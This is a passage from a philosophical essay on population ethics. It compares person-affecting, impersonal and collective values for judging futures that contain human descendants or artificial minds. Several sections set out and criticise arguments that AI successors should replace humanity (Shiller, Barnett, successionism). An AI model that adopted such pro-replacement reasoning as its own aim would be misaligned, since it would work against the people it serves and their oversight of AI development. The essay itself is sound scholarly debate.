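We can avoid choosing a row by letting "later people" refer to different people in different outcomes. A midwife planning a maternity ward for 2040 wants the babies born there to be healthy. She has no particular babies in mind, and her plans may affect which ones are born. Her concern is de dicto, like Ana's hope that the captain of her club, whoever that is, will do well. In Hare's version, what sometimes matters is what would have happened to the person in your position, even if that person never exists, rather than what would have happened to you.

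On this way of speaking, the descendants of the ten are better off in Future 3 than in Future 2 by 10 units each, although no individual descendant is better off. The ten get 40 units in both futures, so someone who cares about the ten and their descendants, whoever those descendants are, prefers Future 3.

Philosophers have built formal theories around a similar idea. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, distinguishes "narrow" views, which match people across outcomes only when they are the same person, from "wide" views. A wide view matches each person with herself where it can, then pairs up the remaining people, usually as many as possible. Suppose we must create either Healthy, with 100 units, or Unhealthy, with 1. A narrow view permits either, whereas a wide view treats them as counterparts and requires us to create Healthy. In Futures 2 and 3, a wide view would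 pair each member of D with a member of E.

The method works smoothly because D and E are the same size. Future 1 has no descendants, so the wish that they fare well applies to no one. Future 4 has 200 later minds, so pairing 100 of them with D or E leaves another 100 unpaired. The concern does not specify whether anyone should fill the role, or how many people should. We can show this by completing the concern in three ways, each based only on those who come after the ten. In the table, we assume that the artificial minds are among them.

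| How to assess the later people | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (more is better) | 0 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Average welfare (more is better) | None | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Total shortfall below 70 units each (less is better) | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

All three methods put Future 3 above Future 2, but they agree on little else. Future 4 is best for later people by total welfare, but having no later people is best by total shortfall. By average welfare, one descendant with 61 units is better than a hundred with 60 each. A person who says she wants future generations to do well, whoever they are, has not told us which of these she means. She might also ignore anybody left unpaired, as on some wide views. She would then add up the welfare of the ten and rank Future 1 first, Futures 3 and 4 equal, and Future 2 last. But wanting whoever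 exists to fare well does not commit her to ignoring unpaired people.

Some philosophers find even the preference for Future 3 hard to reconcile with the freedom not to have children. Spencer asks why, if we may decline to create a happy person and may create a less happy one, it should be wrong to do both at once. One answer is that requirements can be conditional. You may be free to stay out of a burning building, but if you go in, you should not save one child when you could as easily save two. Similarly, the ten might be free to have no descendants but still have reason to favour the better-off group if they have any.

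De dicto concern is about how life goes for the people who live it, but it is not a person-indexed value, because it does not pick out particular people. A woman who takes vitamins before conceiving does so for her child's sake, and it would be strange to tell her that she is merely increasing the amount of health in the world, but her concern does not yet pick out any child. Someone with this concern would not object if we replaced D in Future 2 with 100 equally well-off descendants. Thornley observes that a wide view is hard to reconcile with the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, because creating Healthy instead of Unhealthy need not be better for anybody. Caring about people in general is not enough to make a value person-indexed. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, also wants whoever exists to fare well. Unlike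 the midwife, she counts extra happy people as a gain, but that is a difference in how she adds up welfare, not in whom she refers to.

So the de dicto repair is not person-indexed with respect to later people. Its kind depends on the description it uses. "The descendants of these ten people" refers to the ten, so a concern for their descendants is still tied to particular individuals, though not to those who benefit. "Later members of the human lineage" makes the value collective, and "whoever lives later" makes it impersonal. The swap that replaces D with unrelated human beings distinguishes the impersonal value from the other two. To distinguish those two from each other, we would need an example in which the ten were only some of the humans alive.

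### What if one person becomes two?

Views that rank outcomes by who exists in them need a way to distinguish new people from those who were already there. Thornley argues that they have no good way to do this, given cases in which one person divides into two. He is criticizing person-affecting views, which he defines more broadly than the "worse for someone" principle. He includes any view on which the importance of a person's welfare depends on when she exists, or on whether she actually or necessarily exists. Such views count some people as "extra" and typically imply that we never have to create extra happy people, however many.

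Person-affecting views are appealing partly because they avoid extreme demands. Thornley imagines a choice between giving $4,500 to a malaria charity, which would give a child another 70 years of life, and giving it to a charity that works against nuclear disaster. The second gift would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means a hundred quadrillion future lives of 70 years each, that gift adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. A person-affecting view still lets us save the child, because nearly all of those 700 years would go to people who need never exist.

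Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues unbroken into each of theirs. The table shows several ways her life could go. Anna's number covers the time before any split.

| | No Split | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
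| Anna | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | – | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | – | 100 | 10 | 60 |

Suppose that, in the choice between No Split and Split A, both Lefty and Righty are extra. Then only Anna's own number counts, and No Split is better by 80 to 70. Stricter person-affecting views require us to choose it, and more lenient ones at least permit it. But Split A seems better for Anna. If the surgeons had kept only the left half of her brain, she would have had everything that matters in survival, followed by a wonderful stretch of life. It is hard to see how the survival of the other half could turn this success into a failure. A view meant to reflect what is good for people would thus favour an outcome that is better for nobody.

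Calling just one of them extra would be arbitrary, since the two halves of the brain may be exactly alike. A compromise is to give each half weight. Split C then scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, again less than 80. Yet Split B seems better for Anna than No Split, since she would gain from it if only Lefty existed, and Righty's decent life doesn't make Lefty's any worse. Split C is better for her still, because it has more total welfare than Split B and shares it equally. If both comparisons are right, Split C is better for her than No Split, and the half-weight rule ranks them incorrectly.

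Shulman's point about copying rests on the theory that both people were there all along. One could also appeal to that theory and add that both would exist even if nobody split them. Thornley replies that splitting one person who would have −100 units of welfare into two with −99 each would then count as an improvement for both, even though it nearly doubles the suffering.

The remaining possibility is that neither is extra and both count in full. But this makes the person-affecting view as demanding as the impersonal view it was supposed to improve on. If we add up welfare, we should be willing to replace wonderful lives with a vast number of barely worthwhile ones, provided that we make the new lives by splitting the old. Thornley also imagines humans who split every 70 years, somewhat like amoebae, and who could have a future containing a hundred quadrillion wonderful stretches of life.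 Eight billion living people should then give up nearly everything good in their present lives for a tiny increase in the chance of that future. He puts the required increase at eight in ten million, though dividing eight billion by a hundred quadrillion gives a tenth of that.

The best reply is that the demands are easier to accept when the people who make the sacrifice also receive the benefits. If my successors continue me in every way that matters, giving up my comfort for them is more like saving for my old age than serving strangers who may never exist. Thornley admits that he has "run out of arguments" on this comparison and can only say that a ruinous long shot seems no better to him when he is the one who might benefit. The reply seems to me no weaker than his judgment, and someone who cares strongly about her own survival could reasonably accept it.

 

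The reply is weaker when different people's interests conflict. If both successors count in full, we might have to split one contented person into two rather than relieve the suffering of someone else, who gains nothing from the split. A defender could block this result by giving extra weight to those who are worse off, but Thornley points out that an impersonal view can adopt the same rule, so the person-affecting view gains no advantage. He adds that the outcome with barely worthwhile lives is arguably harder to accept than if those lives belonged to newcomers, because each one continues someone who could have had a wonderful life.

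Thornley also has some sympathy with a shorter argument, which is that we can only stipulate who is identical to whom, not discover it, and that our obligations can't depend on a stipulation. A terminal value can depend on one, since a person may decide that copies of her friends matter to her as her friends do. But she does have to decide. Suppose that the 200 artificial minds in Future 4 were copies of the ten, twenty of each. Under a value that refers to the ten, Future 4 would score 400 if the copies counted as newcomers, 12,400 if each counted in full, and 400 + 600 = 1,000, the same as Future 1, if each counted as a twentieth of a person.

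## Values that count welfare or achievement whoever has it

Someone with an impersonal value does not have to decide whether a copy of a person is that person. If only the amount of welfare matters, the 200 artificial minds count the same whether they are copies of the ten or strangers to them. She still has to choose a rule for combining individuals' welfare into one score, and the best-known rules rank the four futures differently.

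### Total, average and critical-level views

Suppose a future contains n individuals, with welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. Its value V under each rule is:

Total view: V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average view: V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n

Critical-level view: V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

In the last formula, c is a fixed positive level of welfare, and an extra life improves the future only if that life's welfare is above c. If c is set to zero, the formula becomes the total view.

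| Rule | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 5,400 | 6,400 | 12,400 |
| Average | 100 | 49.1 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Critical level, c = 20 | 800 | 3,200 | 4,200 | 8,200 |
| Critical level, c = 58 | 420 | −980 | 20 | 220 |

The total view ranks Future 4 first. The average view ranks Future 1 first, although humanity ends there with the ten, so an impersonal value need not favour a long future. The critical-level view ranks Future 4 first if c is below 57 and Future 1 first if c is above 57.

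The table counts only the further welfare of the ten. If we also count the welfare they have already had, the total and critical-level rankings stay the same, because every future gains the same amount, but the average ranking can change. If each of the ten had already enjoyed 30 units, Future 3 would average 60.9 and Future 4 would average 60.5. The choice between human and artificial successors would then depend on how well the ten people's lives had gone so far, which few people find believable.

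The total view has a more famous problem. If the ten still have 40 units each and their 12,001 descendants have 1 unit each, lives barely worth living, the total is 12,401, which makes this future better than Future 4 on the total view. Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

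The other two views avoid this result, but they imply that adding a miserable life can be better than adding many good ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we add either one person with −10 units or 100 people with 50 each to the ten people at 100. The average falls to 90 in the first case and to about 55 in the second, so adding the one miserable person is better on the average view. It is also better on the critical-level view with c = 58, since her life subtracts 68 and the hundred good lives subtract 800.

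### The highest achievements

Achievement, like welfare, is a general good. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit names two groups of people who would agree with him that extinction is far worse than the death of nearly everyone. One group is utilitarians, who count the happiness that extinction would prevent. The other group cares most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, by which Parfit means the advance towards a wholly just worldwide community. They especially value the highest achievements of these kinds, which they expect to come in later centuries. Parfit thought progress might be greatest in whatever is now least advanced, which he suggested was non-religious ethics.

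A value that counts achievement adds up differently across people from one that counts welfare. If only the highest achievements count, a thousand more competent composers add nothing, and a small population that produces one great composer can be better than a vast population that does not. The four futures specify no achievements, so we cannot rank them by this value until we add some. The value is also less clearly impersonal than it looks. Parfit writes of the advance of mankind, and a person may want human beings in particular to achieve justice, or may want justice wherever anyone can achieve it. The swap that replaces the members of D with unrelated beings would distinguish these two desires, provided that the replacements wrote equally good music and built equally just institutions.

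### Arrhenius's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer formula would avoid all the unwelcome results. Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved that none can. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he showed that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or a preference for an unequal population over an equal one of the same size with a higher total and average. A later theorem, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), uses weaker conditions, which makes it harder to escape. It states that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these, other things being equal:

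1. Egalitarian Dominance. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, then the equal population is better.
2. General Non-Extreme Priority. There is a number n such that, for any welfare level and whoever else exists, n people with very high welfare plus one person at that level are at least as good as n people with very low positive welfare plus one person slightly above that level.
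3. Non-Elitism. Take any three welfare levels, the top one slightly above the middle and the middle one above the bottom. For one person at the top, there is some number of people at the bottom such that moving all of them, including her, to the middle is at least as good. This holds whoever else exists, provided the others' welfare lies between the bottom and the top.
4. Weak Non-Sadism. There is a negative welfare level, and a number of lives at that level, such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
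5. Weak Quality Addition. For any existing population, there is a perfectly equal group with very high welfare, and a number of lives at some very negative level, such that adding the group is at least as good as adding the negative lives together with any number of lives of very low positive welfare.

The first condition is hard to give up. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* uses an even weaker version, on which a population of n people who all have the same welfare is worse than a population of n people who all have the same higher welfare. The total view satisfies the first four conditions but violates the fifth, because enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any amount of torment. The average and critical-level views violate the fourth, as in the example of the miserable person.

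The theorem covers every possible rule, provided that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. The ranking need not compare every pair of populations, so declaring some of them incomparable is no escape. Counting art or knowledge alongside welfare doesn't help either, because the conditions apply to futures that are alike in those respects. Someone with an impersonal value about welfare can still have a consistent one, but she must decide which condition to break. (Peter Eckersley later used theorems of this kind to argue against giving an AI system a single exact objective.)

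Not everyone sees a paradox here. Knutsson points out that people who think positive welfare can make up for others' suffering build this judgment, which he does not share, into their tests of a satisfactory theory. Someone who agrees with him could reject the second condition without regret when the one person is in agony, because on this view no gain to the n others would justify making her agony worse.

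The general public seems to hold several conflicting intuitions at once. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and Goodwin, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good on the whole, so they weighted suffering more heavily than happiness. They thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They preferred higher totals and higher averages, and even approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. For example, adding ten people at −90 to ten people at −100 raises the average to −95 but lowers the total from −1,000 to −1,900. Participants moved towards favouring the total when the researchers prompted them to reflect, which suggests that some of the attachment to averages is a quick response rather than a settled value.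 But a prompt can also push people towards arithmetic, and the experiments don't show how participants would have resolved the conflict after long thought.

### The argument for replacing humanity

All these views leave humanity replaceable. Suppose that 100 artificial minds with 90 units each took the place of E in Future 3. The total would rise from 6,400 to 9,400 and the average from 58 to 85, and the critical-level score would rise by 3,000 whatever the value of c. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), accepts the consequence. His argument runs as follows:

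1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, unfulfillable desires and cruelty.
3. Resources are finite, and artificial minds will be able to turn them into good lives more efficiently than humans can.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of future generations much better, we ought to make it, even when that alters who will be born.
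5. Once we can create such minds, we should therefore engineer the extinction of the human race and devote our resources to them.

Shiller claims that stepping aside for artificial progeny would be the good and decent thing for our species to do. He leaves open whether this would be a duty, and allows that people may have a right to natural children. He does not mean that anyone should be killed or forced to do anything. Each generation might have fewer children than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

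He supports the fourth premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept: we should not make ourselves a little better off if future generations would lose far more than we gain. The premise and the principle could differ if lowering people's welfare were worse than failing to raise it. But because of the non-identity problem, a rule against lowering later people's welfare can only mean that we should not bring about a worse-off population when we could bring about a better-off one, and this applies equally to benefits.

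Shiller answers the objection that struggle and imperfection make human life worthwhile by saying that designers could build in the right amount of imperfection, and that we are unlikely to have been born with the ideal amount. He tells those who would rather improve human beings that new designs will probably be easier to get right than old bodies, which also need food and space. Others value humanity's contribution to diversity, but he thinks artificial minds could be more diverse than we are, and that a token number of humans would preserve whatever value there is in having the species.

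Shiller's argument seems to me weakest in its use of the phrase "future generations". The principle that we shouldn't impoverish later people is appealing because of cases like depletion, where those people are our descendants, whoever they turn out to be. A person can accept the principle in all such cases because she cares de dicto about later members of the human lineage. Shiller needs "future generations" to mean anyone who lives later, whatever their origin, and the comparison with depletion doesn't establish that reading. People who already hold an impersonal value will accept it, and for them the argument is strong.

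John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating artificial successors could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. His argument does not require the claim that they should replace us.

### What follows for AI policy

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) applies the same impersonal reasoning to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems share human preferences. Many people who regard human extinction as the worst of disasters argue that it would destroy nearly all future value. An asteroid might do that, but Barnett expects AI systems that displaced us to build their own civilisation. A total utilitarian would then have to ask how much welfare that civilisation contained. Barnett compares the total utilitarian's answer with the answers of someone who wants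 the human species to survive and someone who cares about those alive now or soon.

| What matters most | Value of alignment research | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare over the long term | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Survival of the human species | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses any non-negligible risk |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the risk of extinction is below 1 in 3 |

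The top row depends on two empirical guesses. Barnett sees no strong reason to expect that AI systems with goals unlike ours would be less conscious than obedient ones, because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once and both kinds of system would have similar training. He also doesn't think humans would do much more than such systems to fill the universe with happy beings, since few humans have that aim.

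A commenter who works on preventing an AI takeover objected that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of welfare. The commenter argued that minds designed specifically to have good lives could contain far more welfare than anything that arises as a by-product of economic activity, so what matters is who would want to create them. If even a tenth of humanity's resources belonged to people who wanted to create such minds, they might cheaply buy most of the computing power from people who preferred land or status. Barnett replied that AI systems might care more about creating them than humans do. Neither has much evidence, so "unclear" is a fair entry for that row. But it does not follow that a total utilitarian can be indifferent, because even a small difference in the chance of a very good future would matter enormously to her.

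Barnett sympathises with the top and bottom rows. He rejects the middle row as speciesist, meaning that it discriminates by species, and asks why anyone would want to preserve "an abstract category like species" instead of actual individuals or things like happiness. This is the two-way choice between actual people and general goods. Someone with a collective value would answer that the human lineage is no more an abstract category than her family.

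### The dispute over successionism

In the past two years, this disagreement has moved beyond philosophy, and writers have begun to call the belief that AI should take over from humanity "successionism". The 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that the belief will spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and people can relieve that pain by adopting an ideology that presents our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain the belief's popularity, but it is no reason to think the belief is false, since true beliefs can also be comforting.

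Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports from a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor". The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether we should hand the flame to a better carrier. The value he expressed is almost purely impersonal. A researcher from a large AI company also told the reporter that humans need not survive at all, but his reason was that AI systems have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. If only general goods mattered, it would make no difference whose writings the systems had learned from. He seems to want successors who are connected to us, though he may accept a weaker connection than most people would.

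Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a larger group. Many technologists reject replacement by separate machines but want "posthumans" to supplant our biological species, and want to become those posthumans themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Torres regards both outcomes as extinction, but the two preferences express different values. Uploading keeps a link to particular people, which is irrelevant to an impersonal value.

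AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes the harshest criticism, calling utilitarians at AI companies an insider threat. It argues that artificial minds might get so much more pleasure from each unit of resources that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. It cites AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% or so because AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's estimates, and much of the article's other support is personal ties between company staff and the effective altruism movement, which are weak evidence of what anyone would do.

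The AI Frontiers article has a better point about compromise. Shulman and Bostrom describe a division in which artificial minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If value is proportional to resources, keeping humanity reduces the total by at most one part in ten thousand, which makes the compromise look easy for a total utilitarian to accept. The article replies that nobody controls the future so exactly. It adds that a utilitarian who had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a much larger sum of welfare would probably gamble with our survival, and on the total view alone that would be the right choice.

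### Williams on taking our own side

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* is the best-known defence of siding with humans. Williams denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which anyone could measure how much human beings matter. Without such a point of view, we make no mistake about our importance to the universe when we matter to ourselves. In ordinary life, "he's a human being" is a reason to help somebody, without first checking his intelligence or capacity for happiness.

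Williams then imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted visitors from space who conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans have gone. Suppose they are right about the welfare. Some humans might offer to help them. To Williams, there seems to be only one question left to ask those humans, "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a defence of animal experiments, raises the question with a malevolent species that attacks us. That case is too easy, since anyone may resist an attacker. Williams's visitors test partiality because they have a good impersonal case, as Shiller's artificial minds do.

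Racists and nationalists have also demanded to know which side people are on, which is why critics call the defence a prejudice. Williams thinks the cases differ because racists seldom offer "because he's white" as a complete reason, and usually add false claims about intelligence or character. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who thinks Williams underestimates the similarities to racism and ignores the arbitrariness of species membership. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on internalism, a disputed theory on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. This last objection is much weaker when the topic is terminal values, since we are then asking what she cares about.

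Williams's contrast doesn't settle the matter, because a racist who gave up every false belief but kept his preference would still be objectionable. A better test is what the partiality leads people to do. If the members of a small nation learned that a neighbouring people would lead happier lives on the same land, but kept having children and teaching them their language, hardly anyone would call that prejudice. Nearly everyone would if they left the neighbours to die of thirst because they were foreigners. Partiality can justify declining to create artificial minds as our successors, which is like the first case except that the minds don't yet exist and so have no claims on us. Once they exist and can suffer, they do have claims, and their not being human is a poor reason to ignore their pain or treat them badly.

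A teaching outline, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raises another objection, that critics of human privilege don't need a cosmic point of view either, since they too are judging from a human standpoint when they say humans are not more important than others. This seems right, so Williams shows only that caring about humanity in particular need not be an error. He gives someone who cares only about general goods no reason to change her mind.

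### Mixed values

Most people care about both general goods and particular people. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, thinks we have strong reasons to care about the people who already exist and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring good lives into being. The strong reasons explain why someone who lets a child drown can't make up for it by having an extra child. The weaker ones explain why a future utopia is better than a barren rock, and they can add up to a great deal when the future could contain many such lives. Chappell denies that this obliges anyone to have children, just as the value of dialysis patients' lives doesn't oblige anyone to donate a kidney.

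A simple way to write such a view is to multiply the welfare of existing people by a weight k greater than 1 and add everyone else's at face value:

V = k × (welfare of existing people) + (welfare of new people)

Future 1 then scores 1,000k, Future 3 scores 400k + 6,000 and Future 4 scores 400k + 12,000. If k is 5, Future 4 scores 14,000, Future 3 scores 8,000 and Future 1 scores 5,000. Future 1 comes first only when k is above 20. Future 3 never beats Future 4, whatever the value of k, because the ten fare equally well in both. The mixed view protects the living from being sacrificed for their successors, but it gives no preference to human successors.

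To get that result, we would have to add a value for humanity itself. James Fanciullo argues against this in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024). He compares the view that only the welfare of future lives makes extinction bad with views that add a further value, such as Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be better than endless generations of misery, so the further value must have a limit.

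Fanciullo illustrates the difficulty with a series of possible futures. Every life is barely worth living in the first future and barely not worth living in the last. He takes the first to be better than extinction and the last to be worse. Each step in the series changes one life from slightly good to slightly bad. If only welfare counts, extinction becomes the better outcome as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones. Someone who also values humanity might accept the same boundary, but then humanity's great worth makes a difference only when welfare is exactly balanced. If she puts the boundary later in the series, she faces Fanciullo's question of what could justify one place rather than another.

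She might answer that the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal around the boundary. If Einstein and Bach are imprecisely equal in genius, for example, one more good paper wouldn't have made Einstein the greater genius. But at some point the future must become definitely worse than extinction, and that point also needs a justification. Fanciullo concedes that the boundary may exist even if we can't find it, and that he hasn't shown such views to be false.

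The difficulty looks less serious in a numerical example. Suppose there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and humanity's continued existence is worth 100 units. Survival and extinction are then equally good when 450 lives are good and 550 are bad. The figure of 100 may have no deep justification, but Chappell's weight on existing people and the critical level c have none either, and even a person who counts only welfare must decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of pain. If such arbitrariness ruled a value out, it would rule out nearly every value that has to be weighed against another. For someone stating her own terminal values, the figure measures how much she cares, and we can find it by offering her trades. If she adds up everyone's welfare equally and also values the continuation of the human line, she will choose Future 3 over Future 4 only if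 that continuation is worth more than 6,000 units to her.

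## Humanity valued as one continuing thing

Someone who would give up 6,000 units of welfare to have human successors instead of artificial ones values something other than welfare. If her value is collective, she is giving up that welfare for the survival of humanity itself, as someone might pay to preserve a particular forest. She then has to say why humanity matters apart from the good lives it contains, and how anyone could tell whether it still exists.

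### Frick on the final value of humanity

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that more happy people will live. The other is that humanity has final value and that sustaining it is the right response to that value.

He tests the first reason with a comparison he calls the Argument from Additional Lives. Suppose that either a trillion people live within one century and humanity then dies out, or ten billion people live in each of the next hundred centuries. The number of lives is the same, and we can suppose they are equally happy. If extinction were bad only because it prevents happy lives, we would have no reason to prefer the long history. Many people do prefer it, which suggests that they care about how long humanity lasts as well as how many people live. But the preference doesn't prove that their value is collective.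 Science and art take time to build up, so someone who cares only about the highest achievements would also choose the hundred centuries.

Frick values humanity much as we value great works of art and natural wonders, which we can cherish and protect without having to want more of them. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve without wanting a second one. For Frick, humanity is special because of its capacity for language, rational thought, morality, art and science, together with its sense of history. He adds that our reason is to keep humanity flourishing, which is not a reason to keep it going regardless of its condition.

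This view fits well with what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection that neutrality is "greedy". Suppose ten people each lose a little welfare and, as part of the same change, a happy child is born. The loss alone makes things worse. But if the birth is neutral, the change as a whole may count as neither better nor worse, as if the birth had cancelled the loss. Valuing humanity for its own sake doesn't answer this objection, but it does avoid another awkward result of neutrality. If extra happy lives add nothing, the absence of any future people seems to be no loss.

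Suppose someone counts the welfare of the ten, regards further happy lives as neutral, and adds L units if humanity continues in a good state. Future 1 scores 1,000, Futures 2 and 3 score 400 + L, and Future 4 scores 400. She ranks Futures 2 and 3 above Future 4 for any positive L, and above Future 1 if L is more than 600. The total view scores human successors 6,000 units below artificial minds only because it counts the artificial minds' extra welfare. If L also rises with how well humanity is doing, Future 3 comes first.

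Finneron-Burns thinks Frick shifts between talking about humanity as a whole and talking about individual humans. He writes that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. She replies that we can have more humans but not more instances of humanity, since even groups of humans living independently on different planets would together make up one humanity. If the principle is about humans, we could respect their value without creating any more of them, and humanity would die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

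I think Frick can answer her if humanity is a lineage rather than the sum of all humans. A human species that arose independently on another planet would then be a second humanity, and we could value ours without wanting that one to exist. We would still have a reason to create some new people, just as a forest needs new trees to survive. The number of people required is vague, but so is the number of trees a forest needs, and we can still preserve forests.

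### What Scheffler's thought experiments show

Samuel Scheffler starts from our attachments rather than from humanity's worth. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He then turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. The Jewish Chronicle's *Jewniversity Samuel Scheffler* explains that everyone now alive in this scenario lives out a natural life. Early deaths therefore can't explain why the prospect is so dreadful.

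Scheffler thinks that if humanity were about to die out, most of us would regard it as a catastrophe and would lose interest in much of what we do. A scientist looking for a cure for diabetes might see little point in carrying on. In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) takes this to show that the value of our projects depends both on what they are about and on the generations that will replace us.

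Scheffler also draws a bolder conclusion, that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He points out that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and that we don't treat this as a catastrophe but would treat the end of humanity as one. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, assigns illustrative numbers to the possibilities to argue that the inference fails.

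| | Later generations follow | No later generations |
|---|---|---|
| We live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| We live normal lifespans | 10,000 | 100 |

Losing later generations removes 9,900 units of value if we are going to die anyway, while losing our own indefinite survival removes only 1,000 if others will follow us. But neither comparison determines the value of the empty cell, where we live on without successors. If it were 10,500, we would rather live on ourselves than have successors. Hiller gives the analogy of a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. She can safely lose all the apples, and will die if she then loses the oranges, but this doesn't mean the oranges were worth more, since she could just as safely have lost them first.

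In our example, Future 1 is roughly the empty cell, since the ten do very well and nobody follows them. Horror at universal infertility is therefore some evidence that L is above zero, but we can't tell from it whether L is above 600. The novel is also an imperfect test because its characters have a selfish reason to miss the next generation. Hiller notes that they hoard goods because no younger people will look after them in old age.

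The reaction doesn't show what we value about humanity, either. Scheffler takes it as a sign that we care about more than experiences and that we want to preserve the things we value. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, replies that people without these commitments would have just as much reason to hope that humanity survives. Someone who thinks only experiences matter, for example, could dread extinction because the last generation would suffer grief and fear. But this reply explains little of our dislike of a painless extinction whose last generation is contented and well cared for.

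In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) gives four kinds of reason for caring about later people. Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself, and are the only ones that have humanity as their object without further explanation. Reasons of valuation come from our attachment to things that would end with humanity, such as singing and friendship, although someone who values singing in general might be satisfied if other beings sang. Reasons of interest arise because the value of our own activities depends partly on people coming after us. Reasons of reciprocity arise because this dependence is mutual, since later people need us in order to exist.

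Which of these matters most is disputed. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that attachment to humanity, rather than the wish to contribute to its well-being, is what justifies caring so much about its fate. If humanity ended but unrelated beings could use the diabetes researcher's cure, her work would still help someone, but this would not console her for the loss of humanity if she were attached to it.

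Hiller also cites a review by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who argues that Scheffler's reasons, at their best, differ less from utilitarianism than he supposes. Reasons of interest seem to her either selfish or redundant. If I want humanity to survive so that my own work will have more point, my motive is badly out of proportion to the stakes, which may be the lives of quadrillions of people. If I want my work to help later people because they matter, that was already a reason to care about them. On love and valuation, Greaves suspects that Scheffler only describes how we feel, and that we feel this way because we recognise that future generations matter in general.

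The complaint about mere description has little force here, since a person can have a terminal value without being able to justify it to others. The suggestion that love of humanity derives from a general concern is more serious. But someone whose love derived entirely from the value of good lives would not object to the lineage swap, and many people may object to it, just as a mother would mind very much if someone replaced her son with an equally happy boy.

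### Love of humanity and concern for future people

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks that when we love humanity, we love a species that has sustained a body of cultural and personal meanings over its history, which is something richer than a biological species. Loving it makes us care about later generations because humanity cannot continue without them. But Wallace denies that this is a direct concern for the fate of individual future people.

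Ana may hope that her club will win the league in 2060, and so hope that it will have good players by then, without having any feelings about those players themselves. The midwife, by contrast, wants the babies of 2040 to be healthy for their own sakes. Most people who love humanity presumably share the midwife's kind of concern as well, but it can conflict with their love of humanity. Wallace mentions that social conditions that meet most people's basic needs might turn out to be hostile to real cultural achievement. Someone who cared only about humanity in his rich sense would then have something to regret in an uncreative world, even if everyone in it was comfortable and content.

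In *On the love for humanity and future generations*, Sauchelli (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim that we love humanity. He uses our reactions to a series of possible futures to argue that we care directly about humanity's survival and flourishing, and that this concern can properly be called love. Such reactions are good evidence about the people who have them, though the infertility case shows how easily one scenario can mix several concerns.

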